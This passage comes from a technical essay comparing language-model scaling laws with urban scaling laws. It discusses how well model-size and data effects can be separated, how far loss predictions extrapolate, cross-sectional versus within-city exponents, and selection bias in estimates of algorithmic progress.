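The two laws also give opposite advice about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. With equal exponents, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α), which is 1 under the first law and about 146 under the second. A developer who had trained models only at 20 tokens per parameter could not tell whether that ratio was far too high or far too low.

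Real exponents are seldom exactly equal, but this helps only slightly. With Hoffmann's original exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, making both the model and its text 15 times larger cuts the parameter term to 40% of its starting value and the data term to 47%. The fit has to separate A from B using that small difference. Kricheli and colleagues measure the difficulty with a condition number, which compares how much information the runs give about the best-determined and worst-determined combinations of A and B. For runs at a single ratio, it grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap quadruples it. They prove similar results for three other formulas, including Kaplan's, where the problem is milder because the exponents are further apart.

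A study of cities would have the same problem if it tried to separate the effects of population and land area using only cities of equal density. This comparison is an inference, and it does not extend to the remedy, because a developer can train a few small models at a different ratio while researchers cannot build cities of other densities.

Kricheli and colleagues offer a test of whether a planned set of ratios is varied enough. For the Chinchilla form, with equal numbers of runs at each ratio k, it requires

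variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + mean of k^(−2β))² / 100

where 100 is the largest condition number they are willing to accept. With β at 0.28, ratios of 20 and 400 pass, while 20 and 100 fail. The test is approximate, and an exact calculation for one ladder that used 20 and 100 gave an acceptable condition number of 80.

Kricheli and colleagues also searched 206 studies and found 24 that fitted a law in both parameters and data and published enough detail to check. Eleven passed and 13 failed, three of them because they used a single ratio. Hoffmann's runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the failures missed the target by less than a factor of four. Kricheli and colleagues take this to mean that the split between parameters and data is poorly determined in those studies, but that the laws are still useful.

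Their experiment used about 1,900 small models. One design fixed the ratio between the amount of text and model size at 12 values between 1 and 5. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, so the ratios varied much more. They fitted four formulas on five collections of text and predicted the losses of runs outside both designs. The second design had the smaller error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with an average error of 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the first.

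The narrow design had the higher R² on its own training runs, 0.985 compared with 0.953, but the lower R² on the held-out runs, 0.837 compared with 0.932. A developer who chose between the designs by their fit to the training runs would have picked the one that predicted the held-out runs less well.

The 97.3% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 1,500 comparisons reuse the same training runs and differ partly in the random starting points of the fit. The models are also tiny, with 5 million to 77 million parameters. In a smaller trial with ratios of 10 to 15, the varied design did better in only 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance.

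Larger public datasets give little evidence that varied designs do better. Across ten collections of runs by other researchers, varied designs won 50% of their comparisons with equally large narrow designs, and in the five collections of fully trained models they won 47%. But few of the varied designs were varied enough to pass the test. When only the varied design passed a looser version of the test, varied designs won between 53% and 76% of comparisons. The algebra holds at any scale, but these results don't show how much it matters for models with billions of parameters.

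### Near-equal R², unequal predictions

Varied ratios help only if the formula has the right shape. Videau and colleagues found that enlarging the model and the training text together helps more than the sum of their separate effects. Their Skaling formula includes this interaction, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out, through an outer exponent k. They compared the two formulas on Farseer and on SK-Grid, their own set of 134 runs, then used them to predict the performance of a few models that were larger and had more training text than any in the fit.

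| Runs | Formula | R² within the fitted range | Average error on the larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK-Grid | Chinchilla | 0.992 | 5.17% |
| SK-Grid | Skaling | 0.998 | 0.70% |
| Farseer | Chinchilla | 0.995 | 2.46% |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.998 | 2.31% |

On SK-Grid, a difference of 0.006 in R² corresponded to a sevenfold difference in error. As with total output in cities, R² is close to 1 because the quantity on the vertical axis varies so much. The Chinchilla form's errors were small in the middle of the grid and grew towards the corners, where models are trained on far too much or far too little text for their size.

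The SK-Grid result rests on only three large runs. On Farseer's seven large runs, the two formulas performed almost equally. On Hoffmann's original data, k was close to 1 and the new formula was little better. The strength of the interaction therefore seems to depend on the text and the training recipe.

Videau and colleagues also fitted both formulas to a set of runs that used less compute. It paired the smallest models with many amounts of text, and the smallest amounts of text with many model sizes. The ratio of text to model size varied widely in this set, but the Chinchilla form's error on the three large SK-Grid runs rose to 14.6%, compared with 1.2% for Skaling. If a formula has the wrong shape, fitting it to runs at the edges of the grid can make its predictions worse.

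The estimate of the irreducible loss, E, also depends on the formula. On SK-Grid it was 1.75 with the Chinchilla form and 1.14 with Skaling, and on Farseer it dropped from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that E is really zero. None of their runs came close enough to it to show whether the loss was levelling off or only falling more slowly, and a lower k can look like a higher E over the range they tested. An estimate from such data is therefore a poor guide to the best loss a language model could reach.

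At very small scales, other curves can clearly outperform the power law. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small networks on 25,000 to 3.2 million words of transcribed speech recorded in children's homes. Before looking at the results, they wrote down five criteria that a power law with a floor would have to meet, covering the precision of the exponent, comparison with rival curves, closeness of fit, prediction of left-out points and agreement between different samples of text.

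None of Feng and Frank's main fits met all five conditions. For the smaller network, the power law had an R² of 0.965, which many researchers would have accepted. But a log-linear curve, in which each doubling of the data lowers the loss by a fixed amount, fit better. Its score on the corrected Akaike criterion was 58.5, against 71.9 for the power law. Lower scores are better on this criterion, which, like the BIC, penalises extra parameters. When Feng and Frank left out each of the eight data sizes in turn, the power law typically predicted the missing loss to within two standard deviations for no more than two of them.

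A log-linear curve cannot hold at every scale because it eventually predicts a negative loss, much as the logarithmic curve for cities predicted no output for some small towns. Feng and Frank limit their conclusion to their own setup. They trained every network with the same settings, and when they tried seven alternatives, the original settings were never the best. Some of the departure from a power law may therefore come from poor tuning at certain data sizes.

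### Predicting the loss of much larger models

Developers have nevertheless had some success predicting the loss of large models from small ones. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law in compute, with a floor on the loss, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and reported that the final loss on a body of private code closely matched the curve. OpenAI also predicted scores on some programming problems, which is harder. The report does not disclose GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit.

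DeepSeek published a similar result in 2024. It fitted a curve to much smaller training runs, and its models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters both fell close to that curve. DeepSeek reported that the prediction extended to about 1,000 times the compute of the small runs.

Recent cases are easier to check but extrapolate less far. The three large models in SK-Grid used about ten times the compute of the biggest run in the fit, and Skaling predicted their losses to within 0.7% on average. In 2026 Will Held and the Marin Community, an open project that develops language models, released the Delphi models with a report, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. Mlodozeniec and Frei use four ladders, including one by Held and colleagues, and also extrapolate by a factor of 300.

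These successes are consistent with the finding that many fits are equally good. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped the full range of forecasts that the data allow, and a forecast within that range can still turn out right. Several accurate predictions in a row would suggest that the usual fitting methods tend to avoid the extremes of the range. But published results probably make these methods look more reliable than they are, since companies have little reason to announce failed predictions. Small errors in loss can also correspond to large errors in compute. Near Chinchilla's scale, lowering loss by 1% takes about twice the compute, so a developer who can predict loss to within 1% may still misjudge the compute needed by a factor of two.

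Despite the single-ratio problem, a developer who keeps the ratio fixed can still make such predictions, because they need only the combined value of the bracket, which a single-ratio ladder determines well. Videau and colleagues tested this by sorting the Farseer runs into 14 groups by ratio and holding out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute. A simple power law with a floor, fitted separately to each group, predicted the held-out losses with an average error of 1.0%, compared with 2.3% for one Chinchilla formula fitted to all the groups together. For ratios between 10 and 40, the simple law's error was 0.8%, slightly lower than Skaling's 0.9%.

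The simple law cannot be used to predict loss at a different ratio of training text to model size, and developers often have reason to change that ratio. According to *About Delphi*, a page on one of the models by the hosting company FriendliAI, the Delphi recipe is designed for compute-optimal training, and a smaller model trained on extra text may be preferable for heavy use. To predict the smaller model's loss, a developer needs separate values for A and B, and therefore training runs at more than one ratio.

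## Does a pattern across cities describe how one city grows?

A developer who extrapolates from a training ladder predicts the loss of another, larger model. Similarly, an urban exponent can be used to predict the wages or roads of another, larger city. Bettencourt and his co-authors went further and applied their exponents to single cities as they grew. That step assumes cross-sectional exponents, measured across many cities at one time, equal longitudinal exponents, measured within one city over time. Researchers have since compared the two kinds of exponent in several countries and found that they seldom match.

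### Traffic delay in 101 American cities

In *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, Depersin and Barthelemy (2017) used estimates of the time that drivers in 101 American cities lost to congestion each year from 1982 to 2014. They measured a city's size by its number of car commuters, roughly 35% of its population, and found that using population instead did not affect their conclusions. In 2014 the slope across cities was 1.23. Pooling all the years gave 3,333 data points and a slope of 1.36, with a margin of error of 0.01.

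Hardly any individual city followed that slope. In 31 cities, delay rose as a power law of the number of commuters, but the exponents averaged 2.46, and only two were below 1.5. The pooled slope implies that delay per commuter rises by 28% when the number of commuters doubles, whereas the average exponent of 2.46 implies that it nearly triples.

About 40% of the cities changed slope partway, usually abruptly. Their exponents averaged 5.35 before the change and 1.32 after it. The later average is close to the pooled slope, but the cities varied widely around it. In Birmingham, Alabama, the slope fell from 5.7 to about 1 in 1998, so delay per commuter stopped rising. The distance each commuter drove stopped rising in the same year, which may be part of the reason. In Albuquerque, delay per commuter fell in the later period even as the city grew. The remaining 30% of cities fit no common pattern.

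Depersin and Barthelemy conclude that congestion depends on a city's history as well as its size. They point out that Paris in 1840 and Phoenix in 1990 both had about a million people, but nobody would expect the two cities to develop alike afterwards. The exponents for individual cities are rough, because the number of commuters grew by a factor of only 1.2 to 6 over the period. Traffic may also be a poor test. Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, objects that changes in local transport policy and commuting habits also affect delay, and that their effects are hard to separate from the effect of size.

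### How single cities add up to a slope

Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *On the Meaning of Urban Scaling*, worked out how the paths of individual cities combine into a cross-sectional exponent. Let x be the logarithm of a city's population and y the logarithm of its wages, built area or traffic delay. Over a short period, each city moves along a nearly straight line with its own intercept c and its own slope m:

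y = c + mx

The least-squares slope across cities at one date is cov(x, y)/var(x), the covariance divided by the variance. Replacing y with c + mx gives

b = cov(x, c)/var(x) + cov(x, mx)/var(x)

Now write each city's slope as the average slope M plus that city's difference from it, m − M. Since M is the same for every city, cov(x, Mx) is simply M × var(x), and the result is

b = M + cov(x, c)/var(x) + cov(x, (m − M)x)/var(x)

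The cross-sectional exponent is therefore the average longitudinal exponent plus two corrections. One depends on whether larger cities have higher or lower intercepts, and the other on whether they have steeper or flatter slopes. If all cities share one slope, the second correction disappears and the formula reduces to the one Kirkley derived for a single snapshot.

Suppose three cities have 100,000, 1 million and 10 million people. On a base-10 logarithmic scale that starts at 100,000, their sizes are 0, 1 and 2. Each city's built area grows in proportion to its own population, so all three slopes are 1. The intercepts are 0, −0.3 and −0.6, so each city uses about half as much land per person as the next smaller one. The logarithms of their areas are then 0, 0.7 and 1.4, and the slope across the cities is 0.7. In the formula, M is 1, the covariance of size and intercept is −0.2 and the variance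 of size is 0.67, so the correction is −0.3. A planner who applied the exponent of 0.7 to the smallest city would expect it to need five times the land if its population grew tenfold, but the city would need ten times the land.

This algebra holds for any data, including data on a set of AI models, which limits what it can prove. Marquis and Barthelemy estimated each city's slope and intercept over windows of about five years, calculated the cross-sectional exponent from them, and found that it closely matched the measured one. The match confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about how cities work. They had fitted the intercepts to the same data, so an error in a city's slope would largely cancel against an error in its intercept.

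The size of each correction also depends on the unit used to count population. Counting in thousands instead of single people changes every intercept and moves part of one correction into the other, but their sum stays the same, so only the sum has a meaning independent of the unit. Marquis and Barthelemy found that the two corrections were large for wages and traffic delay and mostly cancelled.

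### Built area and wages

The empirical case against reading an exponent measured across cities as a growth law rests on how much it differs from the exponents of individual cities over time. For built area in 19 cities, Marquis and Barthelemy found an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 across cities, but a nearly linear relation between area and population within each city. Power laws fitted to the individual cities had exponents averaging 1.06, with a spread of 0.36. Nineteen cities are too few to estimate the exponent across cities precisely, though many earlier studies also found values below 1.

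Marquis and Barthelemy also show how such a gap can arise. Some cities spread at one density for decades, then switch to using less land for each new resident. The switch comes at a different population in each city, but larger cities are more likely to have passed it. Larger cities therefore tend to have lower intercepts, and the slope across cities falls below 1 even though each city's area stays roughly proportional to its population within each phase.

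The gap is much wider for wages. Across 363 American metropolitan areas between 1969 and 2015, the cross-sectional exponent stayed near 1.13, while the average exponent within cities was usually between 4 and 5. Taken literally, an exponent of 4.5 means that a city's total wages rise by more than half when its population grows by 10%.

Several quantities in China show the same pattern. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) followed 275 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2016 (from 2006 for electricity) and rechecked the American traffic data.

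| Quantity | Average exponent across cities | Average exponent within cities |
|---|---|---|
| Built area, China | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Road length, China | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Household electricity, China | 1.05 | 2.74 |
| Economic output, China | 1.14 | 3.18 |
| Traffic delay, US | 1.29 | 2.41 |

For built area and road length, the average exponent from comparing cities and the average from following each city over time lie on opposite sides of 1. Larger Chinese cities use less land per person than smaller ones, but most cities used more land per person as they grew. Individual cities' exponents for built area ranged from −6 to 14, and the average of 1.17 leaves out the most extreme tenth of cities.

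### A line that rises for every city

In every row of the table, the exponent within cities is higher than the exponent across cities. Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*, offer an explanation that is consistent with the cross-sectional law. Wages per head tend to rise over the decades in cities of all sizes, including those whose population hardly changes. On a graph of wages against population, the whole scaling line moves up, so its prefactor rises while its slope stays the same. A growing city moves to the right because it has more people and upwards because the line has risen. Fitting a slope to the city's path attributes both movements to population, which makes the exponent higher.

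The size of the effect is easy to calculate when growth is steady. If the prefactor grows at a rate g and a city's population at a rate p, the city's output grows at a rate of g + bp. Dividing by p gives the slope of its path:

longitudinal exponent = b + g/p

Suppose b is 1.12 and wages per head rise by 2% a year at every city size. A city whose population grows by 1% a year then has a longitudinal exponent of 3.12. If its population grows by only 0.1% a year, the exponent is 21.12, and if it shrinks by 1% a year, the exponent is −0.88. The same cross-sectional law holds in all three cases. Even an American exponent of about 4.5 could result from wages per head rising by 4% a year at a given city size while population grows by 1.2%.

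Bettencourt and colleagues therefore regard very large longitudinal exponents as spurious and prefer cross-sectional ones, which they also consider closer to their theory. In an article by Marshall (2020), *'Rosetta stone' for urban scaling makes sense of how cities change*, Bettencourt said that time and population size "need to be treated separately because they express different phenomena". Long records suggest that the scaling line can shift while its slope, the exponent, stays about the same. *Analyzing urban scaling laws in the United States over 115 years* covers 857 metropolitan areas from 1900 to 2015 and finds exponents for land and roads close to theoretical values throughout, though they varied between regions. Yet cities today use more land and road than cities of similar population once did.

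Marquis and Barthelemy accept the mathematics of this reply but not the conclusion. The two exponents coincide only if the prefactor stops rising, the cross-sectional exponent stays constant and cities remain close to the line, a combination they regard as rare. They also attribute the exploding exponents to describing each city by a power law with a fixed prefactor. In their own data on built area, each city follows a straight line whose slope may change at some point, and this description doesn't produce exploding values when growth is slow.

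That alternative lets the prefactor change over time, as Bettencourt's group does. The remaining disagreement is whether the prefactor rises by about the same amount in every city. If it does, the cross-sectional exponent and a national trend together describe how a typical city grows, but they do not if each city has its own trend. Xu and colleagues measured this directly by subtracting the growth that the cross-sectional exponent implies from each city's actual growth. For built area, the remainder differed between cities and depended on their size. Large cities had a larger remainder before 2008, when the cross-sectional exponent rose, and a smaller one afterwards, when the exponent fell. Even so, the exponent stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 throughout.

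### Swedish wages

Keuschnigg tried to remove the national trend from wages in 73 Swedish labour markets between 1990 and 2012. The data cover only Swedish-born men, 1.12 million of them, so changes in women's employment and in immigration don't distort the result. The slopes are for the average wage, so a slope of 0 means that size has no effect.

The slope was 0.027 across labour markets in 1990 and 0.039 in 2012, but it averaged 0.819 within individual labour markets over time. The national rise in wages could alone account for most of that last figure. The average wage rose by 66% after inflation, and a labour market that doubled its workforce while its wages rose by that much would show a slope of 0.73 even if size had no effect on wages.

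When Keuschnigg controlled for national output per head and local education, the slope within labour markets fell from 0.819 to 0.191. Using records of individual men to control also for education, work experience, employment, private-sector jobs and moves between labour markets reduced it to 0.094. With these controls, doubling a labour market's size goes with a 6.7% higher average wage over time, compared with 2.7% across labour markets in 2012. The paper's figures of 9.4% and 3.9% come from reading the slopes directly as percentages per doubling.

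Keuschnigg concludes that wages scale superlinearly within Swedish cities, but that the gap between 0.094 and 0.039 casts doubt on the idea that cities are scaled versions of one another. The gap is hard to interpret because the lower figure comes from a comparison without any of these controls, and the higher one may still include some of the national trend. That trend may remain because Keuschnigg adjusted for output per head but not separately for each year, and the workforce grew so steadily everywhere that its size closely tracked the year. The fall from 0.819 to 0.094 is more informative, and it favours Bettencourt's reply.

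### Brazilian output and water pipes

*On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* (Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2020) examined 5,507 Brazilian cities from 1998 to 2014. The cross-sectional exponent for economic output averaged 1.04, and the slopes for individual cities over time were steeper. When the researchers divided each city's output by the national prefactor for that year, the slopes still differed between cities but were centred on the cross-sectional exponent.

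This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A least-squares line passes through the average of all the cities each year. If the line's slope stays at 1.04, subtracting its upward shift from year to year leaves that average point moving along a slope of 1.04. The correction was therefore almost certain to work for the cities taken together, however individual cities changed.

The correction did fail for the length of water pipes, where it moved the slopes further from the cross-sectional exponent. That exponent was falling over the period, possibly because smaller towns were still catching up with larger ones in building their networks. When the exponent changes, the fitted line tilts, and its prefactor (its height at a population of one) can change a great deal even if the line hardly moves among real cities. Dividing by the prefactor then distorts every city's path.

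Ribeiro and colleagues also derived the formula for a rising prefactor and compared it with each city's slope and population growth. The curve fitted well, but they used a cross-sectional exponent of 1.15 for output, not the 1.04 they had measured. Because the curve fits with either value, the fit is not a test of the exponent. It mainly shows that slow-growing cities have unstable slopes. When they kept only fast-growing cities, the average slope approached the cross-sectional exponent, but only 13 cities remained at the highest cutoff, a fourfold increase in population.

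### When the two exponents agree

The critics have shown that a cross-sectional exponent does not forecast how one city will change. With an exponent of 1.12, a city that grows by 20% should gain about 2% in wages per head from its size. The national trend may add many times that, and the city's own history may add or subtract more. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010) had themselves found that such differences fade slowly. The correlation between a city's past and present distance from the scaling line decays over about 19 years for patents and 35 years for income. By that estimate, three quarters of the correlation for income remains after a decade.

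Bettencourt and colleagues have shown that a steep path over time does not refute the cross-sectional law. But their defence also undercuts the group's earlier claims about individual cities, since anyone forecasting one city's growth has to predict the prefactor separately. Lobo, Bettencourt and Ortman (2025), in *Urban scaling theory*, attribute some of the continuing criticism to misunderstandings about the purpose of the research. This objection is harder to explain that way, because the 2007 paper did make claims about individual cities.

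A better test would compare cities over the same years and check whether those that grew faster also gained more per head. The national trend would cancel out if it affected fast-growing and slow-growing cities equally. Even a clear result would not show whether population growth caused the gains or the gains caused the growth, because rising wages attract people.

Marquis and Barthelemy give an example of a cross-sectional exponent that can have a direct meaning, the exponent of about 3/4 that relates animals' energy use to their body mass. It is informative to the extent that animals are scaled versions of one another and their individual histories matter little. In the decomposition, this means that animals share one slope and their intercepts are unrelated to size, so both corrections vanish. Biology also has no equivalent of the steady rise in wages, since a mouse of a given mass uses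 about as much energy now as it did fifty years ago. Even so, an individual animal stops growing at maturity and doesn't follow the line up to the sizes of much larger species.

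## Does a trend across published models show what scaling up will do?

Language models that one developer trains with one recipe can be scaled versions of one another in a stricter sense than animals are. But much of the public evidence about AI progress comes from comparing models that many companies built with different data, methods and budgets, or from tracking the best score from month to month. In both cases, factors other than compute also change between data points, so a slope fitted against compute can include gains that had other causes.

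### Three kinds of evidence

A training ladder is an experiment, because the developer sets the size of each model and keeps the recipe (network design, data and training method) as constant as possible. A comparison of published models is more like a comparison of cities in a single year. No experimenter assigned the compute budgets, and the companies with the largest budgets may also have the best engineers or the cleanest data. A trend in record scores tracks the whole field over time, much as a national wage series tracks a whole country. Over that time, budgets grow, recipes change and more models compete for the record.

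| Evidence | One data point | What can change along with compute | Closest urban objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ladder | A training run | Little, if every size is equally well tuned | The slope depends on what is counted and on the curve chosen |
| Published models | A released model | The developer's data, methods and skill | Larger cities have different industries, and size gets the credit |
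| Record scores over time | A record-setting model | All of these, and the number of models | National growth lifts every city, and population gets the credit |

The last column is an inference from the statistics that the two fields share. Kirkley's objection that prefactors differ between cities does not apply to a ladder of models trained at different sizes with one recipe, because those models share a prefactor by design.

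The protection is incomplete. Kaplan's warm-up period was the same for every model, but it handicapped the small ones. A ladder with a single ratio of tokens to parameters also can't separate the effects of model size and data. Kricheli and colleagues cite DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained models at 100 tokens per parameter. Eight forms of scaling law failed to beat a naive comparison at one model size there.

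Ladders also forecast well only over a limited range of compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used Pythia models trained with less compute to predict how often the family's 12-billion-parameter model solved test problems. The forecasts were useful when the smaller models came within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When they all fell further below the target, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

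### Three developers and a misleading slope

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each gain 0.3 points on some capability scale whenever they multiply their training compute by ten. B has ten times A's compute and a recipe that adds 0.2 points at the same compute, and C has the same advantages over B. The table gives scores relative to A.

| Developer | Training compute | Points from compute | Points from recipe | Score |
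|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10^24 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 10^25 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A straight line with a slope of 0.5 passes through all three points. The urban decomposition splits this slope into the average slope within developers, 0.3, and a correction of 0.2 because the larger developers start from a higher level. If A buys ten times as much compute and changes nothing else, it gains 0.3 points, not 0.5. To match C, it would need about 2,150 times its present compute, not the 100 times that the line implies. This error can't be detected from the fit, because the R² is 1.

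Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, derived the general form of this bias. Let D be the number of training tokens, β the true exponent, and ε the logarithm of how much more effectively a developer uses its data than its contemporaries do. If the model is large enough and the irreducible loss small enough to ignore, the estimated exponent tends towards

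β × [1 + cov(ln D, ε) / V]

where V is the variance in ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. The worked case fits the same pattern. There, a recipe worth 0.2 points is equivalent to two thirds of a tenfold increase in compute, so the slope is 0.3 × (1 + 2/3), or 0.5.

The bias can go in either direction. Companies with the most data may also have the best methods, which would make the estimated exponent too large. But a company with better methods can lead the market on a modest budget, so it has less reason to scale up, which would make the estimated exponent too small. Whitfill simulated data in which efficiency improved by 45% a year. The standard estimation method gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

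Whitfill suspects the real correlation may be negative. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study that pooled hundreds of published models, estimated the data exponent at about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments give about 0.37. Taken at face value, the gap means the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this estimate a first pass, because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways, including the size of the models.

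### Scaling laws for 485 published models

Real model families differ in their slopes as well as their levels. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected training records for 485 published models from more than 40 families and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. For each family, they fitted the Chinchilla form to all but the largest models, then used the fit to predict the largest models' loss.

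All five parameters of the law varied widely between families. Some of this variation may come from the fitting. Across most families, the prefactor A increased with its exponent α, and B with β, which would happen if errors in the prefactor and exponent offset each other.

The best predictions were typically off by about 4% of the loss, while assuming that the large model would only match the smaller ones gave an average error of 18%. Training the same network again from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%, so Choshen and colleagues do not expect a scaling law to do much better than 4%. But by Besiroglu's fit, a 4% difference in loss near Chinchilla's scale corresponds to at least a tenfold difference in compute.

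They also tested whether one family's scaling law could predict another family's loss. They took the values of A and α from an earlier study and estimated the other parameters from models of a single size in the new family. For OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, the predicted loss of a 7-billion-parameter model was off by less than 1% when estimated from 1-billion-parameter runs. For OPT, a family from Meta, the predicted loss of the 175-billion-parameter model was off by 37% when estimated from an 8.7-billion-parameter model, and by 15% when estimated from a 30-billion-parameter one. A borrowed exponent can therefore give accurate predictions for somewhat larger models but fail for much larger ones, and the small model's results don't show at what size the predictions begin to fail.

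Choshen and colleagues predicted final losses more accurately when they included losses recorded during training, even though unfinished learning-rate schedules distort those losses. They had to drop the first 10 billion tokens, which cut the errors for OPT and Pythia from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. The losses from one model's training can therefore help predict how loss varies across models, whereas the slope for one growing city is often several times steeper than the slope across cities.

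### Observational scaling laws

Most open model families contain only three to five sizes, too few to fit a scaling law reliably. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to pool families despite their differences. They began with the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then reduced the eight tests to a few shared factors using principal component analysis, which finds weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first factor, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

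The method then uses two relations. Within a family f, each capability factor S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

Each model family has its own slope θ_f and level ν_f, so developers may differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The second relation is the same for all families. It links the factors to performance on a harder task through an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between. Differences in efficiency don't distort this second fit, because it is based on each model's test scores rather than its compute.

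Ruan and colleagues tested the second relation on models outside the fit. They generally fitted it to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the other 30. Performance followed a smooth curve on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Predictions from the capability factors were far more accurate than predictions from compute. Using only weaker models, the researchers also predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of multi-step computer tasks. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The curves predicted the newer models' performance well.

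Few comparisons of published models have undergone a test as strict as that last one. But the curves use a model's scores on some tests to predict its probable scores on others. To forecast the effect of ten times more compute, a developer also needs the family's own θ_f and ν_f, and therefore still needs several models trained with the same recipe.

Later work returned to compute. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose study Kricheli and colleagues describe, used models that had gone through further training after the main run and estimated the upper boundary of capability at each level of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from recipes directly. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.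 With y as the share of correct answers after an allowance for guessing, they fitted

ln[y/(1 − y)] = slope × log C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect gives each of ten major companies its own level. The slope for those companies comes from comparing models made by the same company, so this method would return 0.3 in the worked case.

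The slope was 0.79 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Among 122 models from the major developers, it fell from 1.10 in the half with less compute to 0.47 in the half with more. The choice of slope affects the conclusion that scale drives the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top scorers of the first and last periods, the score rose from 30% to 85%, or 2.5 in log-odds, while compute grew about 5,000-fold. At the pooled slope of 0.79, compute accounts for 2.9, more than the whole gain. At the higher-compute half's slope of 0.47, it accounts for 1.7, about two thirds of the gain.

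Mertens and colleagues found little support for the assumption that richer developers have better recipes. They estimated that companies that trained larger models were considerably less efficient, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relation. Its direction matches what Whitfill suspected.

Even with the developer effect included, the estimated effect of compute still absorbs some of the gains from better recipes if a company improves its recipe faster than its rivals while its budget grows. Efficiency also varied greatly within companies, with a developer's models at the 90th percentile needing 41 times less compute for a given score than those at the 10th. The 809 models provide fewer than 809 independent data points, because 770 of the entries are versions of 211 base models.

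### Algorithmic progress as a rising line

Researchers call a fall in the compute needed for a given performance algorithmic progress. They usually treat it as a change of level. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write a model's capability as

capability = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute. Progress means that b rises while k stays the same, just as national growth lifts the urban scaling line without tilting it. In a power law for loss, the equivalent is a falling prefactor with a fixed exponent.

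To avoid the three-developer problem, they estimated k only within families that share a recipe, then used it to calculate b for every other model. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The uncertainty is large because each family has only four models, and estimates across the families range from no fall to a factor of 50.

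The same numbers show why a line through frontier models misleads. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, compute adds about 0.24 units of capability a year and better recipes add 0.30. Plotting capability against compute along the frontier would give a slope of 0.38, more than twice the slope within a family, because it includes the gains from better recipes. Plotting a growing city's wages against its population greatly overstates the effect of population for the same reason.

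Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether k stays fixed, so they assumed it does. Gundlach and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption for loss by training transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design they replaced, at a range of small sizes. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found that loss fell as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. When they removed four improvements made to transformers since 2017, the exponent hardly changed, at 0.089.

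If two recipes have the same exponent, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute at every scale, but if the exponents differ, the multiple grows with scale. Switching from LSTMs to transformers changed the slope of the scaling line as well as its height. An LSTM needed 7.9 times a transformer's compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times the transformer's compute to reach 2.5 above it. By the fitted exponents, each further tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies this ratio by about 2.4.

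Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, these results imply that the changes Gundlach and colleagues considered together made training about 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose value grows with compute: the switch to transformers and the move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between parameters and data. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain was perhaps 20-fold. The same inventions have therefore produced much faster progress for large developers than for small ones.

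The direction of this finding is more certain than its size. The largest transformer in the experiment had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating to tens of thousands of times the compute used. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fit at 10^16 operations fixed, changes the result from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. Better settings for large LSTMs, which few people have looked for, might also narrow the gap.

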